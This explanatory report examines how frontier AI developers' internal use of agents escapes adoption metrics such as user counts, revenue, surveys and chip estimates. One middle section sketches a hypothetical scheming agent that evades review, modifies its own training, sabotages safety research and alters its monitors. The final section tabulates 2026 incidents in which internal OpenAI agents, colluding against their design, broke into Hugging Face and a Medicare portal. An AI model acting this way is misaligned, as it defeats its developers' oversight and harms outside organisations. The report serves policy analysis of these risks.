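# AI developers' internal use of agents and why public adoption figures miss it

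## Adoption metrics, internal use and the claim that one misses the other

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, use those models heavily. Their staff use them to write code, run experiments, and train and monitor other models. A growing share of this work goes to AI agents, which work through many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour "agent-workdays" for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the staff's total working time.

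The usual measures of AI adoption, such as weekly users, revenue and the share of firms with a subscription, describe people outside the AI developers, so they leave out the developers' own use of agents. Governments or developers that wait for these figures to rise before acting may miss some risks from agents that are already present inside the developers. How far this is true, and what could fill the gap, depends on a few terms that writers on the subject do not always use in the same way.

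### Terms

An **agent** is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser, with little human input between steps. A chatbot can draft an email that proposes a meeting, while an agent can also check the calendar, pick a free hour and send the email. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a similar distinction, stating that an agent's tools determine what it can do in the world beyond writing text.

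**Internal deployment** means making a model available for work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. A developer that lets its engineers fix bugs with an unreleased model has deployed that model internally, and the bug-fixing is **internal use**. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that some researchers treat the two terms as synonyms. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) define internal deployment more narrowly, reserving the term for systems available exclusively to the developing organisation. Yet Kwon and Casper's first example is Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic can connect to its private code and infrastructure but also sells, so it fits the wider definition more easily.

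An **external adoption metric** measures use by people or firms outside the developer, such as the number of Europeans who use ChatGPT in a month. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports a more detailed one, the share of weekly active users who use plugins, which is 21% at the customers it calls frontier firms and 9% at typical firms.

A **capability evaluation** tests what a model can do under set conditions, regardless of who uses it. For example, an evaluator might give a model fifty broken programs and count how many it repairs. The result doesn't show how much people will use the model, just as a driving test doesn't show how many miles the candidate will drive next year.

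A **trigger** is a measured condition that, once met, sets off a safeguard, a review or a legal duty. It can be based on usage or on test results. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on large online platforms, sets its trigger at 45 million average monthly users in the Union. Developers' own safety policies mostly rely on tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan for "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold", which flags that a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of testing.

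### Why time safeguards by adoption at all?

Many harms grow with the number of people exposed, as Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They define a model's reach as the number of people who directly interact with it, and they look for risks that exist only when reach is large. Their main example is bias. If a chatbot tends to argue against AI regulation whenever a user brings it up, this hardly matters in a single conversation, but across millions of conversations it could shift public opinion.

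A widely used chatbot need not be near the technological frontier. A trigger based only on capability evaluations would miss a mediocre model with a hundred million users, and Röttger and colleagues think harms from wide use are almost certainly happening already.

Usage can also be observed directly, whereas a test result only supports an inference about what happens in the world. That inference can be wrong in either direction. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes how a tight limit on the amount of text an agent may process can halt it early and understate its ability, and how one specific weakness can make an agent nearly useless in practice even as its overall scores rise. An agent can also reach the right answer through unsafe steps that a score for the final result does not capture. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises a related concern that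 a provider's periodic report may be accurate when written and still omit what matters most about how its agents behave. It recommends that regulators maintain continuing visibility into real use.

Stein's study is a working example of adoption data as early warning. It covers 177,436 publicly available tools for agents and tracks downloads of the small programs, called servers, that supply them. Between January 2025 and February 2026 downloads rose from 0.08 million to 14 million. Servers with a payment function went from 47 to 1,578 over the same months, which interested the UK financial authorities enough to join a trial of the method. Public tools can run ahead of mass-market products, too: an unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its assistant and eight months before OpenAI did. (Downloads are a rough proxy. Stein could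 not observe whether anyone's agent went on to call the tools.)

European law already contains triggers of this sort. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, which lists the grounds for treating a model as a systemic risk, presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. It also lists the number of registered end-users, along with benchmarks and capability evaluations. To count users, Röttger and colleagues propose that providers serving more than a certain number of users report each month how many of them sent more than *N* requests to a given model, with *N* still to be decided. They reject public stand-ins such as search volume or news coverage as too far removed from actual use.

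The Digital Services Act shows that an adoption trigger can be slow even for the risks it suits. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT had come under the Act's stricter rules. These oblige OpenAI to assess and reduce risks from illegal content and risks to minors and to users' mental health, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). ChatGPT had reported 159 million monthly users for the six months to March, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (The Next Web, 2026). That was about three and a half times the threshold, and the designation came five months after the counting period ended.

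### Where the objection came from

The argument that AI models can be dangerous before release was first made about pre-launch testing, not adoption figures. In January 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, published the post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which criticised reliance on testing a model just before its public launch. Pre-launch testing makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices, where the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public before it has any customers, through theft of the model, misuse by staff, or agents inside the company that pursue goals nobody intended. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, monitor that use, and disclose their policies for managing the risks. It still considered pre-launch testing necessary, but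 not sufficient.

The same argument applies to adoption metrics. If a check just before release comes too late for some risks, a count of users comes even later, because it cannot start until after release.

In a report published by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in April 2025, Stix and colleagues predicted that the most advanced AI systems would be used first inside the companies that built them. They gave two commercial reasons. A developer gains most by automating its scarcest labour, its own AI researchers, and it may not want rivals to use its best model. They warned that policymakers who considered only released systems would leave "a serious blind spot". They admitted that their evidence was thin. They cited GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before release, and an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT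 in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

Kwon and Casper stated the problem concisely in a January 2026 paper on gaps in American and European AI law: "External deployment generates observable signals while internal deployment does not." A released product brings user reports, press coverage, outside research and scrutiny from competitors, regardless of what its maker chooses to publish. Information about an internal system comes out when the company decides to release it, which has happened more often since that paper. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a follow-up to the Apollo report, quotes Anthropic's figure of approximately 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic volunteered that figure, and no outsider could have obtained it by counting customers.

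### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, these sources support an argument that runs as follows.

1. Some risks from agents arise from their use inside the developer.
2. That use can be large before comparable public use exists.
3. External adoption metrics do not record it.
4. So a trigger that depends on adoption can fire too late for those risks.
5. So some other signal is needed, either capability evaluations or disclosure by the developer.

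Whether agents can do harm from inside the developer (premise 1) is partly a theoretical question, since someone has to describe how an internal agent could cause damage. It is also an empirical question, and incidents are direct evidence. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that the first series of real but bounded loss-of-control incidents occurred in 2026, and that all of them originated in internal deployment. The premise does not cover theft, which is on METR's full list of risks. A thief can steal a model that nobody is using, so even a perfect count of internal agents would not measure that risk.

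The claim about scale (premise 2) is entirely empirical, and the evidence for it is company figures and the gap between a model's first internal use and its release. Whether internal use is "comparable" to public use depends on the unit. Counted in people, internal use is always small, because a developer's staff is tiny beside a public of hundreds of millions. It looks large only in other units, such as agent running time or computing cost. OpenAI says that its median researcher now uses more than $600 of computing a day at the prices it charges customers, and that the 90th-percentile user in its research organisation uses more than $7,000. Under the counting rule that Röttger and colleagues propose, that heavy user and a student with a few homework questions would each add one to the total, provided both sent more than *N* requests. Their proposal does extend to models on private company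 networks, but it would still miss the scale of the work because it counts people.

Premise 3 looks true by definition, since a measure of outside use does not measure inside use. Stein says as much of the tool data, which in his view needs to go together with data on "private, internal agent tools". A critic could reply that a metric can track something it does not count. If customers take up coding agents a couple of months after the developer's own engineers do, and at a similar rate, then public figures are a delayed but usable guide to what goes on inside. Only a comparison of the two over time can settle this. *Enterprise signals* hints at a wide gap, since it describes even the leading customers' adoption as a fraction of what is possible and points to OpenAI's internal usage for the potential. (A company with subscriptions to sell has reasons to put it that way.)

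Premise 4 follows from the first three only if harm can occur after internal use becomes heavy but before the adoption threshold is crossed. Testing this requires evidence of when internal use grew, when incidents happened and when the trigger took effect. A trigger tied to a particular model can come too late. An unreleased model has no registered business users, so the presumption in Annex XIII cannot apply to it, however many agents run on it inside the company. With a trigger tied to a whole service, the problem is what the resulting duties cover rather than when they begin. ChatGPT passed the European threshold long ago, but the duties that followed concern illegal content, minors and mental health, and do nothing about an agent with access to a developer's training code.

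The conclusion (5) is a practical judgement that also assumes the substitutes work better than what they replace. The great advantage of capability evaluations is that they can take place before anyone outside the company has used the model. Like the driving test, however, they do not measure use, so a score does not show how many copies are running or what the company lets them do. The review of safety frameworks advised the developer with the "alert threshold" to monitor other indicators as well as capabilities. Disclosure could supply the missing facts about use, but it depends on the developer's candour. *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that outsiders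 often cannot assess internal use meaningfully without direct access to the developer's systems. Judging the conclusion therefore requires knowing how well tests predict behaviour at work and whether anyone can check what developers report.

### A strong claim and a modest one

This argument concerns only risks from internal use, and adoption metrics remain useful for other risks. For a biased chatbot with a hundred million users, a count of users is close to the ideal measurement. Stein's payment data would be just as hard to replace with a test, because a financial regulator wants to know how many agents are in a position to move money, and a test of one agent's skill with a payment tool would not measure that.

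If premises 1 to 3 hold, the argument supports the modest claim that adoption metrics miss one class of risk, those that arise inside the developer. Röttger and colleagues could accept this claim without changing their proposal, because they offer reach as one criterion among several and say that risks from reach and risks from frontier capabilities may have distinct profiles.

People also disagree about how much the modest claim matters. Röttger and colleagues write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". In their account, severe scenarios come from capability, and they see no consensus on how probable those scenarios are. METR and Apollo Research worry about internal use because they think some of those scenarios could begin there. Anyone who shares that worry will think a warning system based on adoption misses the worst cases, but someone who finds the severe scenarios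 far-fetched could accept the modest claim and still prefer that regulators spend their time on the chatbots people already use.

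## How agents with no outside users can still create risk

The earliest work on how agents can do harm from inside the company that built them was theoretical. Most of it dates from early 2025, before developers ran agents in large numbers. Stix and colleagues worked through scenarios in which a developer loses control of its agents or a few people quietly gain too much power, and METR listed similar dangers more briefly. Together they describe three pathways to harm. Agents can speed up AI research, so that dangerous capabilities arrive sooner than outsiders expect. A misaligned agent can work on the code or data used to produce later models. And a few insiders can gain abilities that nobody outside the company can check or match.

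### What exposure means without customers

An internal agent's exposure depends on what it can reach, whereas a public product's is roughly the number of people who use it. Stix and colleagues loosely sort this reach into three kinds of permission. Access permission lets an agent read things, such as the company's source code, training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a model, which are most of what a thief needs to run a copy). Write permission lets it produce things the company will use, such as training code for the next model. Execute permission lets it put things into effect, for example by merging code without an engineer's approval or directing other agents.

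More computing power and more running agents increase how much agents can do with the permissions they have. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecast in February that the effective workforce of each leading developer would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them agents. Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents in August is already within the tens of thousands forecast for the middle stage. But the number of agents is a poor measure of risk unless their permissions are also known, because a thousand agents that can only read documentation are probably less dangerous than one that can edit the training data.

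Internal agents may also run with weaker safeguards. Developers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which they keep from the public because these models comply with every request, including harmful ones. Safeguards often make a model less capable, and a company has less commercial reason to perfect them on a tool no customer sees. Stix and colleagues admitted that much of this was speculation, because in April 2025 there was no public evidence of what internal systems had permission to do.

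### Research that speeds up out of sight

Stix and colleagues illustrate the first pathway with an imaginary company. They assume that algorithms normally improve about threefold a year, so that after a year, training a model to the same level takes a third of the computing power. The company builds an AI system good enough at research to raise this to ninefold, which is two normal years of progress in one. Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it is a doubling, since tripling would mean a 27-fold improvement each year. The company then puts the better system that results to work on research, and the cycle repeats.

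Outsiders would have no new model to try. They might not see a burst of data-centre construction either, because in this scenario the gains come from better software running on chips the company already has.

Faster progress shortens the time people have to react. A developer that keeps replacing its research agents with better ones has less time to test each generation, and a government that plans around released models may prepare for the wrong thing. Faster progress causes harm only through something else, such as theft, misuse or an agent that works against its developer, which is why Stix and colleagues call automated research a catalyst. Exposure here consists of the share of research that agents do and the computing power they have for experiments.

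A developer can automate most of its research and still gain less speed than one might expect, because the tasks left to people take as long as before. If agents do a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days: 80 days of coding and experiments, and 20 days of people deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If agents do the coding and experiments ten times faster, that work takes 8 days and the project takes 28. The overall speedup is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Making the agents' part a hundred times faster would raise this only to 4.8, and no agent could get it past 5 without taking over some of the human work.

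The feedback loop therefore depends heavily on *p*. If the first round of faster research produces an agent that can also do half of the remaining human work, *p* rises to 0.9 and the gain to 5.3, even though the agents work no faster than before. The example also suggests that commercial pressure will fall on human work, which takes up 20 of the project's 28 days before *p* rises. If people spend some of that time checking the agents' work, checking is an obvious thing to cut. Stix and colleagues expected agents to produce code faster than engineers could comfortably review it.

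### Does the loop sustain itself?

Amdahl's law does not settle whether each round of improvement makes the next one faster, because ideas may also get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of economic models to study this. Recursive self-improvement usually means AI systems building their own more capable successors, but people use the term for anything from mild feedback to runaway growth. The paper therefore focuses on "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the computing power for training and other outside inputs stay fixed. Even a fully automated laboratory could slow down if each discovery made the next one much harder.

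Their condition is that three quantities, multiplied together, come to more than 1:

- **The return to research**, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. They put this at 1, since they assume that both have roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capabilities.** They put this at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. On this estimate, a threefold improvement in algorithms adds about seven points to a model's score.
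- **The effect of capabilities on research effort.** They have almost no direct evidence for this one, so they work out how large it would have to be.

The answer is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must add at least 15% to research effort. At that rate, a threefold improvement in algorithms adds seven points, which roughly triples research effort, and that effort produces another threefold improvement. If each point adds less, the loop fades unless someone adds more researchers or chips.

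To roughly estimate the real productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models 16 points apart. The older is from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic engineers were reporting in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain per point even lower. They also think the gain per point is rising, so an average over the period may understate what the latest models add.

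The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that algorithmic progress across the whole development process is tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, using that figure in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself if the engineers' numbers are right. But faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and the recent surge in developers' use of agents suggests that effort is growing faster. In a July note for METR (2026), two of these researchers called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

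Several bottlenecks could stop agents from rapidly accelerating AI research. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Some algorithmic improvements may help only in larger models, so they would be of limited use without more chips. Agents may also lack research "taste", the judgement of which ideas are worth trying. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, to capture the common complaint that agents collect only the low-hanging fruit. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency, however good the agent.

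These limits matter less for premise 1 than for forecasts of runaway progress. Even a single year of research at three or four times the usual speed would be enough to surprise outsiders. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most economically useful work. Revenue and adoption could then grow at their usual pace while research inside the developer sped up.

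### Agents that work on their own successors

A model is misaligned when its goals, and therefore its behaviour, differ from what its developers intended. This can happen when developers reward the wrong thing in training, or when a model behaves well in training and then badly in unfamiliar situations. Stix and colleagues worry most about "scheming", in which a misaligned system secretly pursues its goals while appearing to cooperate.

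In one hypothetical example, an agent has the broad assignment of improving AI research. It cuts the cost of training to a third, and its impressed developers give it harder work and more freedom. Then it runs into lengthy ethics reviews, legal questions and people who want to change its assignment. Getting around these obstacles improves its results, and training rewards better results, so the habit grows stronger with each success. Eventually the agent has a lasting tendency to gather resources and evade oversight, and it has the permissions to do both. It might modify its own training process, sabotage safety research that could expose it or its successors, or subtly alter the systems that monitor it.

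All of this can happen on the company's own network, without any customers. The company is exposed through agents' write and execute permissions on training code, training data and monitoring tools, and the exposure grows with the number of copies at work and the share of their changes that nobody reviews. METR warned that an agent might misbehave even before internal deployment, while its developer was still training or fine-tuning it.

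For this scenario to happen, training has to reward the evasions, the tendency has to persist across tasks and carry over to later models, and the developers have to keep missing it. When Stix and colleagues wrote, they could cite only experiments in controlled settings, where models had schemed incompetently.

Agents could also cause harm through ordinary mistakes, which requires fewer assumptions than a hidden goal. Stix and colleagues mention that staff at some companies apparently adapt models into their own variants, which are hard to track. A variant may accidentally contain harmful code, and a colleague may reuse it without checking. An agent's mistake could spread in the same way. Developers also take the general concern seriously, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI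 systems.

### A few people with a model nobody else has

In the third pathway, the agents may do exactly what they are told, and the danger comes from the people giving the orders. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's next model. They could use it for persuasion, intelligence gathering or hacking, either deliberately from the start or by drifting gradually from harmless uses. Large-scale wrongdoing usually needs many people, and a coup needs especially many. Agents could replace these people, any of whom might refuse or leave a paper trail.

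An insider might be able to give agents orders secretly. An employee who controls the system prompt, the standing instructions that start every conversation with a model, could tell the company's agents to act in that employee's interest. In a somewhat similar case involving a public product, the system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok 3 reportedly included an instruction in early 2025 to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer seemed to confirm the reports. Outsiders would not be in a position to notice such an instruction in an internal model.

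Secrecy also makes people easier to fool. METR gives the example of image generators without safeguards, which can produce extremely realistic pictures. People who don't know that such a tool exists have less reason to suspect a fake and may believe it is real.

The risk here depends on how much more capable the insiders' model is than anyone else's, and on how much computing power they can direct without scrutiny. Counting users, even inside the company, could be misleading because the risk could rise as the number of users falls. Restricting a model to three executives makes a leak or a careless mistake less likely, but it also removes the colleagues who might have objected.

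The theory is weakest on how large the gap would be. As long as several developers have comparable models, insiders at one of them have at most a head start. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research could turn small technical leads into large differences in power, so the most extreme scenario, in which a company rivals a state, depends on that acceleration. Ordinary misuse doesn't depend on it, because one employee with a grudge and a helpful-only model may be enough.

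### The objection that impact follows adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, dispute the idea that a leap in AI capability would quickly change the world. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that transformative effects will take decades. *Lab vs. Life* analyzes this claim in detail. New technology passes through several stages before it has much effect. For example, a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains that someone has to turn a new language model into a legal research tool, and law firms then have to adopt it. Narayanan's slides on the essay add a later stage of adaptation, when the way people use the technology changes more deeply.

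*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) centres on the claim that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. They apply the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that many of the limits on what AI can do come from regulation and how organisations work, so an AI system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

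METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) shows how much forecasters disagree about whether faster research inside a developer would quickly transform the economy. In a pilot survey, eight AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times faster before 2029, and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. They still disagreed widely about whether such an acceleration would bring extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that the deeper disagreement is about how faster research would affect the world.

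The objection is much weaker against harm that begins inside the company. Internal use is a form of deployment, and a developer's research department is one of the easiest places for a new AI tool to spread, because the people who built it work there and don't need to be sold on it. An agent could corrupt training data there even if law firms and other outside businesses were slow to adopt AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, makes a different counterargument, that AI's impacts may be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies.

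Narayanan and Kapoor respond separately to the second pathway. They think people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, and that this does not seem particularly hard. If they are right, a misaligned agent in the development pipeline is a manageable problem. The loss-of-control incidents of 2026 suggest that control is harder than they think, though the damage was bounded. They also concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

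*Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that developers cannot build general human-level AI in isolation, which would support the use of adoption metrics more directly. If models need experience of messy real work to become broadly capable, a developer that kept its best system to itself would fall behind, and public use would grow along with capability. This would shrink the lead that the third pathway depends on. The possibility is less reassuring for agents that do AI research, because a developer has plenty of coding and experiments in-house for them to practise on.

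Shortages of computing power and human judgement slow the research loop and limit how far one company can pull ahead, but they do not stop an agent that already has permission to edit the training code. Even Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing agents, into an early-warning system that detects when agents cross capability thresholds, rather than wait for adoption figures. They think crossing these thresholds is necessary for large real-world effects but not always sufficient.

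### Risks that do need the public

Mass fraud differs from all three pathways. It needs many criminals with access to capable agents, or a few with access to very many victims, and measures of public use can capture at least part of that growth. They can also capture at least part of the growth in outsiders' use of a company's model for cybercrime.

Other harms emerge only once people start using a product. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the harmful effects of flattering chatbots, including what the press calls "AI psychosis", surprised most observers. Data on who uses a chatbot, and for how long, can at least show where to look for such harms.

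An agent used only inside a company can still harm people outside it. For example, it could introduce a flaw into a model's training data. No adoption metric will reflect that flaw while the model stays inside the company. Once the company releases the model, the flaw can reach everyone who uses it. User numbers would then give a fair idea of how many people it could affect, but the flaw would have been easier to catch earlier.

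## What outsiders can measure: users, revenue, computing power and incidents

People outside a developer can count its customers, add up its sales, estimate how many chips it runs and read about its accidents. According to premise 3 of the argument, external adoption metrics do not record internal use. Checking this requires looking at whom companies and researchers count for each metric, what unit they use, and at what point they exclude a developer's own agents. Chip estimates and accident reports are not adoption metrics, but they might contain traces of internal agents that customer counts would not.

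### Users, sales and surveys

The best-known figure for a chatbot is its number of weekly users, which usually means the accounts that sent at least one request in the past seven days. A developer's staff all but disappear in such a count. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users and the developer's staff hold 5,000 of the accounts (an illustrative number, not any company's real headcount). Their share of the total is

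5,000 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.0004%

or one account in 240,000. It stays at 0.0004% whether each account runs one agent or a thousand. Even if the company counted every agent as a user, six agents per account would bring the share to only 0.0025%. Companies also tend to announce user numbers in round figures. Rounding to the nearest 100 million can hide up to 50 million people, which is ten thousand times the staff in the example. The real share may well be zero, since staff who work with an unreleased model probably reach it through internal tools that never feed into the public count.

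Revenue includes only what customers pay, so it excludes the work a developer's agents do inside the company. An agent that repairs the company's training code, for example, adds to costs but not to sales. Those costs appear in the accounts under research or computing, alongside much larger items.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of outside use, because companies book it differently. Many customers reach a developer's models through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, which keeps part of the money. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI before 2026 booked 20% of what customers paid for its models on Microsoft's cloud, whereas Anthropic books the whole amount and treats its partners' share as an expense. Since renegotiating its contract in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of those Microsoft sales, so its revenue no longer reflects them. OpenAI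 estimated that its own accounting methods would have reduced Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion in early 2026 by about $8 billion. A regulator who tied a safeguard to revenue would have to settle these accounting questions, and the figure would still leave out the agents that developers use internally, because no customer pays for them.

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey counts firms instead of people. Every two weeks the Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses about their recent activity, including whether they have used AI, and publishes the share that answer yes. This is a reasonable way to track how AI spreads across the economy, but it cannot show how heavily any one firm uses it. A frontier developer is one firm among millions, if it is in the sample at all, and would presumably have answered yes since the Bureau first asked about AI. An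 architect's office where one person drafts letters with a chatbot would give the same answer. OpenAI's correct answer was yes both before and after the agents' running time in its research organisation overtook the staff's.

Developers also publish studies of what customers do with their models. Anthropic's Economic Index, for instance, sorts samples of conversations with its Claude models by the kind of work involved. These studies describe work more directly than the other measures do, and they can show early on that customers have started handing whole tasks to a model. But they often report shares of conversations, which can hide growth in the total. If coding makes up a third of use in both January and June, the amount of coding could still have grown tenfold. The samples also come from customers, so they leave out the developer's own staff. A developer could analyse its staff's conversations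 in the same way, but outsiders would depend on the company to publish the result.

Ordinary bookkeeping leaves internal use out of all four measures even if no one hides it, so premise 3 is literally true. A critic can still reply that external use might rise and fall with internal use, or that the agents must show up in some other public figure, most obviously computing power.

### Tracing agents through chips

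Large numbers of chips are hard to hide because they require buildings, electricity and a lot of money. Epoch AI uses this evidence to estimate how much computing power the largest developers have. According to its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they use, so Epoch AI often starts from electrical capacity or spending. It expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

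OpenAI's computing power is the easiest to estimate because the company has published the capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), converted the 2025 figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power.

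An H100 in a data centre draws about 1,450 watts once its server and other equipment are included, so 1.9 gigawatts could supply about 1.3 million of them. OpenAI also uses newer chips, such as Nvidia's GB200, which draws about 2,090 watts but has the peak speed of 2.5 H100s. A fleet that includes them gets more computing out of the same electricity. OpenAI has not published its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling shortly before. This raises the estimate to 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation, from reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and typical rental prices, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

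Other developers' computing power is harder to estimate. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI has to guess how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products, and its estimate ranges from 1.0 to 2.6 million chips. All these figures describe the chips available to a developer. Epoch AI does not model how many are in use at any time.

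Estimating what the chips are used for requires more assumptions. For 2024, Epoch AI relied on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models, mainly to serve customers) and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two and doubled the research figure to get the amount spent that year. This brought research and development (R&D) to $5 billion, almost three quarters of the total. In 2025, R&D spending rose to around $8 billion, but its share fell to about half because spending on serving customers grew faster. The share going to R&D is therefore a poor guide to how much research is going on, and it doesn't show whether people or agents are doing that research.

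Total R&D computing spending does not reveal how much a developer uses agents internally, because it includes too much else. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. As at OpenAI, the final training runs of released models accounted for only a small part of that spending, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The cost of running a coding agent that helps a researcher would fall in this remainder if the developer books it as research rather than inference. Outsiders do not know even how OpenAI separates training from research.

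Watching the chips more closely might not help outsiders distinguish training from internal use. Training changes a model's weights and inference only runs the model, but training now includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, the developer runs the model on tasks over and over and rewards the successful attempts. From outside, an agent practising software repair in a training run would probably look much like one repairing the company's own software.

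Some estimates also assume that spending on computing rises and falls with revenue. To estimate what OpenAI spent on running its models from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its flagship, Epoch AI assigned those months a share of the year's inference spending in proportion to their revenue. This is a sensible way to study whether a model made a profit, but it could not have revealed a burst of internal use in those months, because that use would have brought in no revenue.

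Internal agents may also use too small a share of a company's computing power to show up in estimates of the total. If each of the 5,000 hypothetical staff accounts used $2,000 of agent time a day, which is between the figures for OpenAI's median researcher and its heaviest users, the total would be $3.65 billion a year at customer prices. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, so the agents would account for about 7% of the budget, or less if they cost OpenAI less to run than it charges customers. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing power has an uncertainty range of more than 25% in each direction, so agent use could triple without a detectable change in the total. If OpenAI moved chips from experiments to agents, the total would not change.

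Chip estimates work better as an upper limit, since a developer cannot run more agents than its chips can support. A jump in that limit would be a good reason to ask the developer questions. But raw computing capacity, the usual measure, understates how fast the limit is rising. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that worldwide capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

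### Break-ins as evidence

When a developer's internal agent breaks into someone else's system, it leaves evidence outside the company. Two break-ins by OpenAI agents in the summer of 2026 give an idea of how long that evidence can take to become public.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in began | 11 July | 18 June |
| Organisation found out | By 16 July, on its own | 11 September, from an OpenAI email sent the day before |
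| OpenAI identified its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Public learned of the break-in | 16 July | 24 September |
| Public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible | 21 July | 24 September |
| Days from break-in to public attribution | 10 | 98 |

Agents taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. They were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched for the experiments. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to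 release, and which never had public users.

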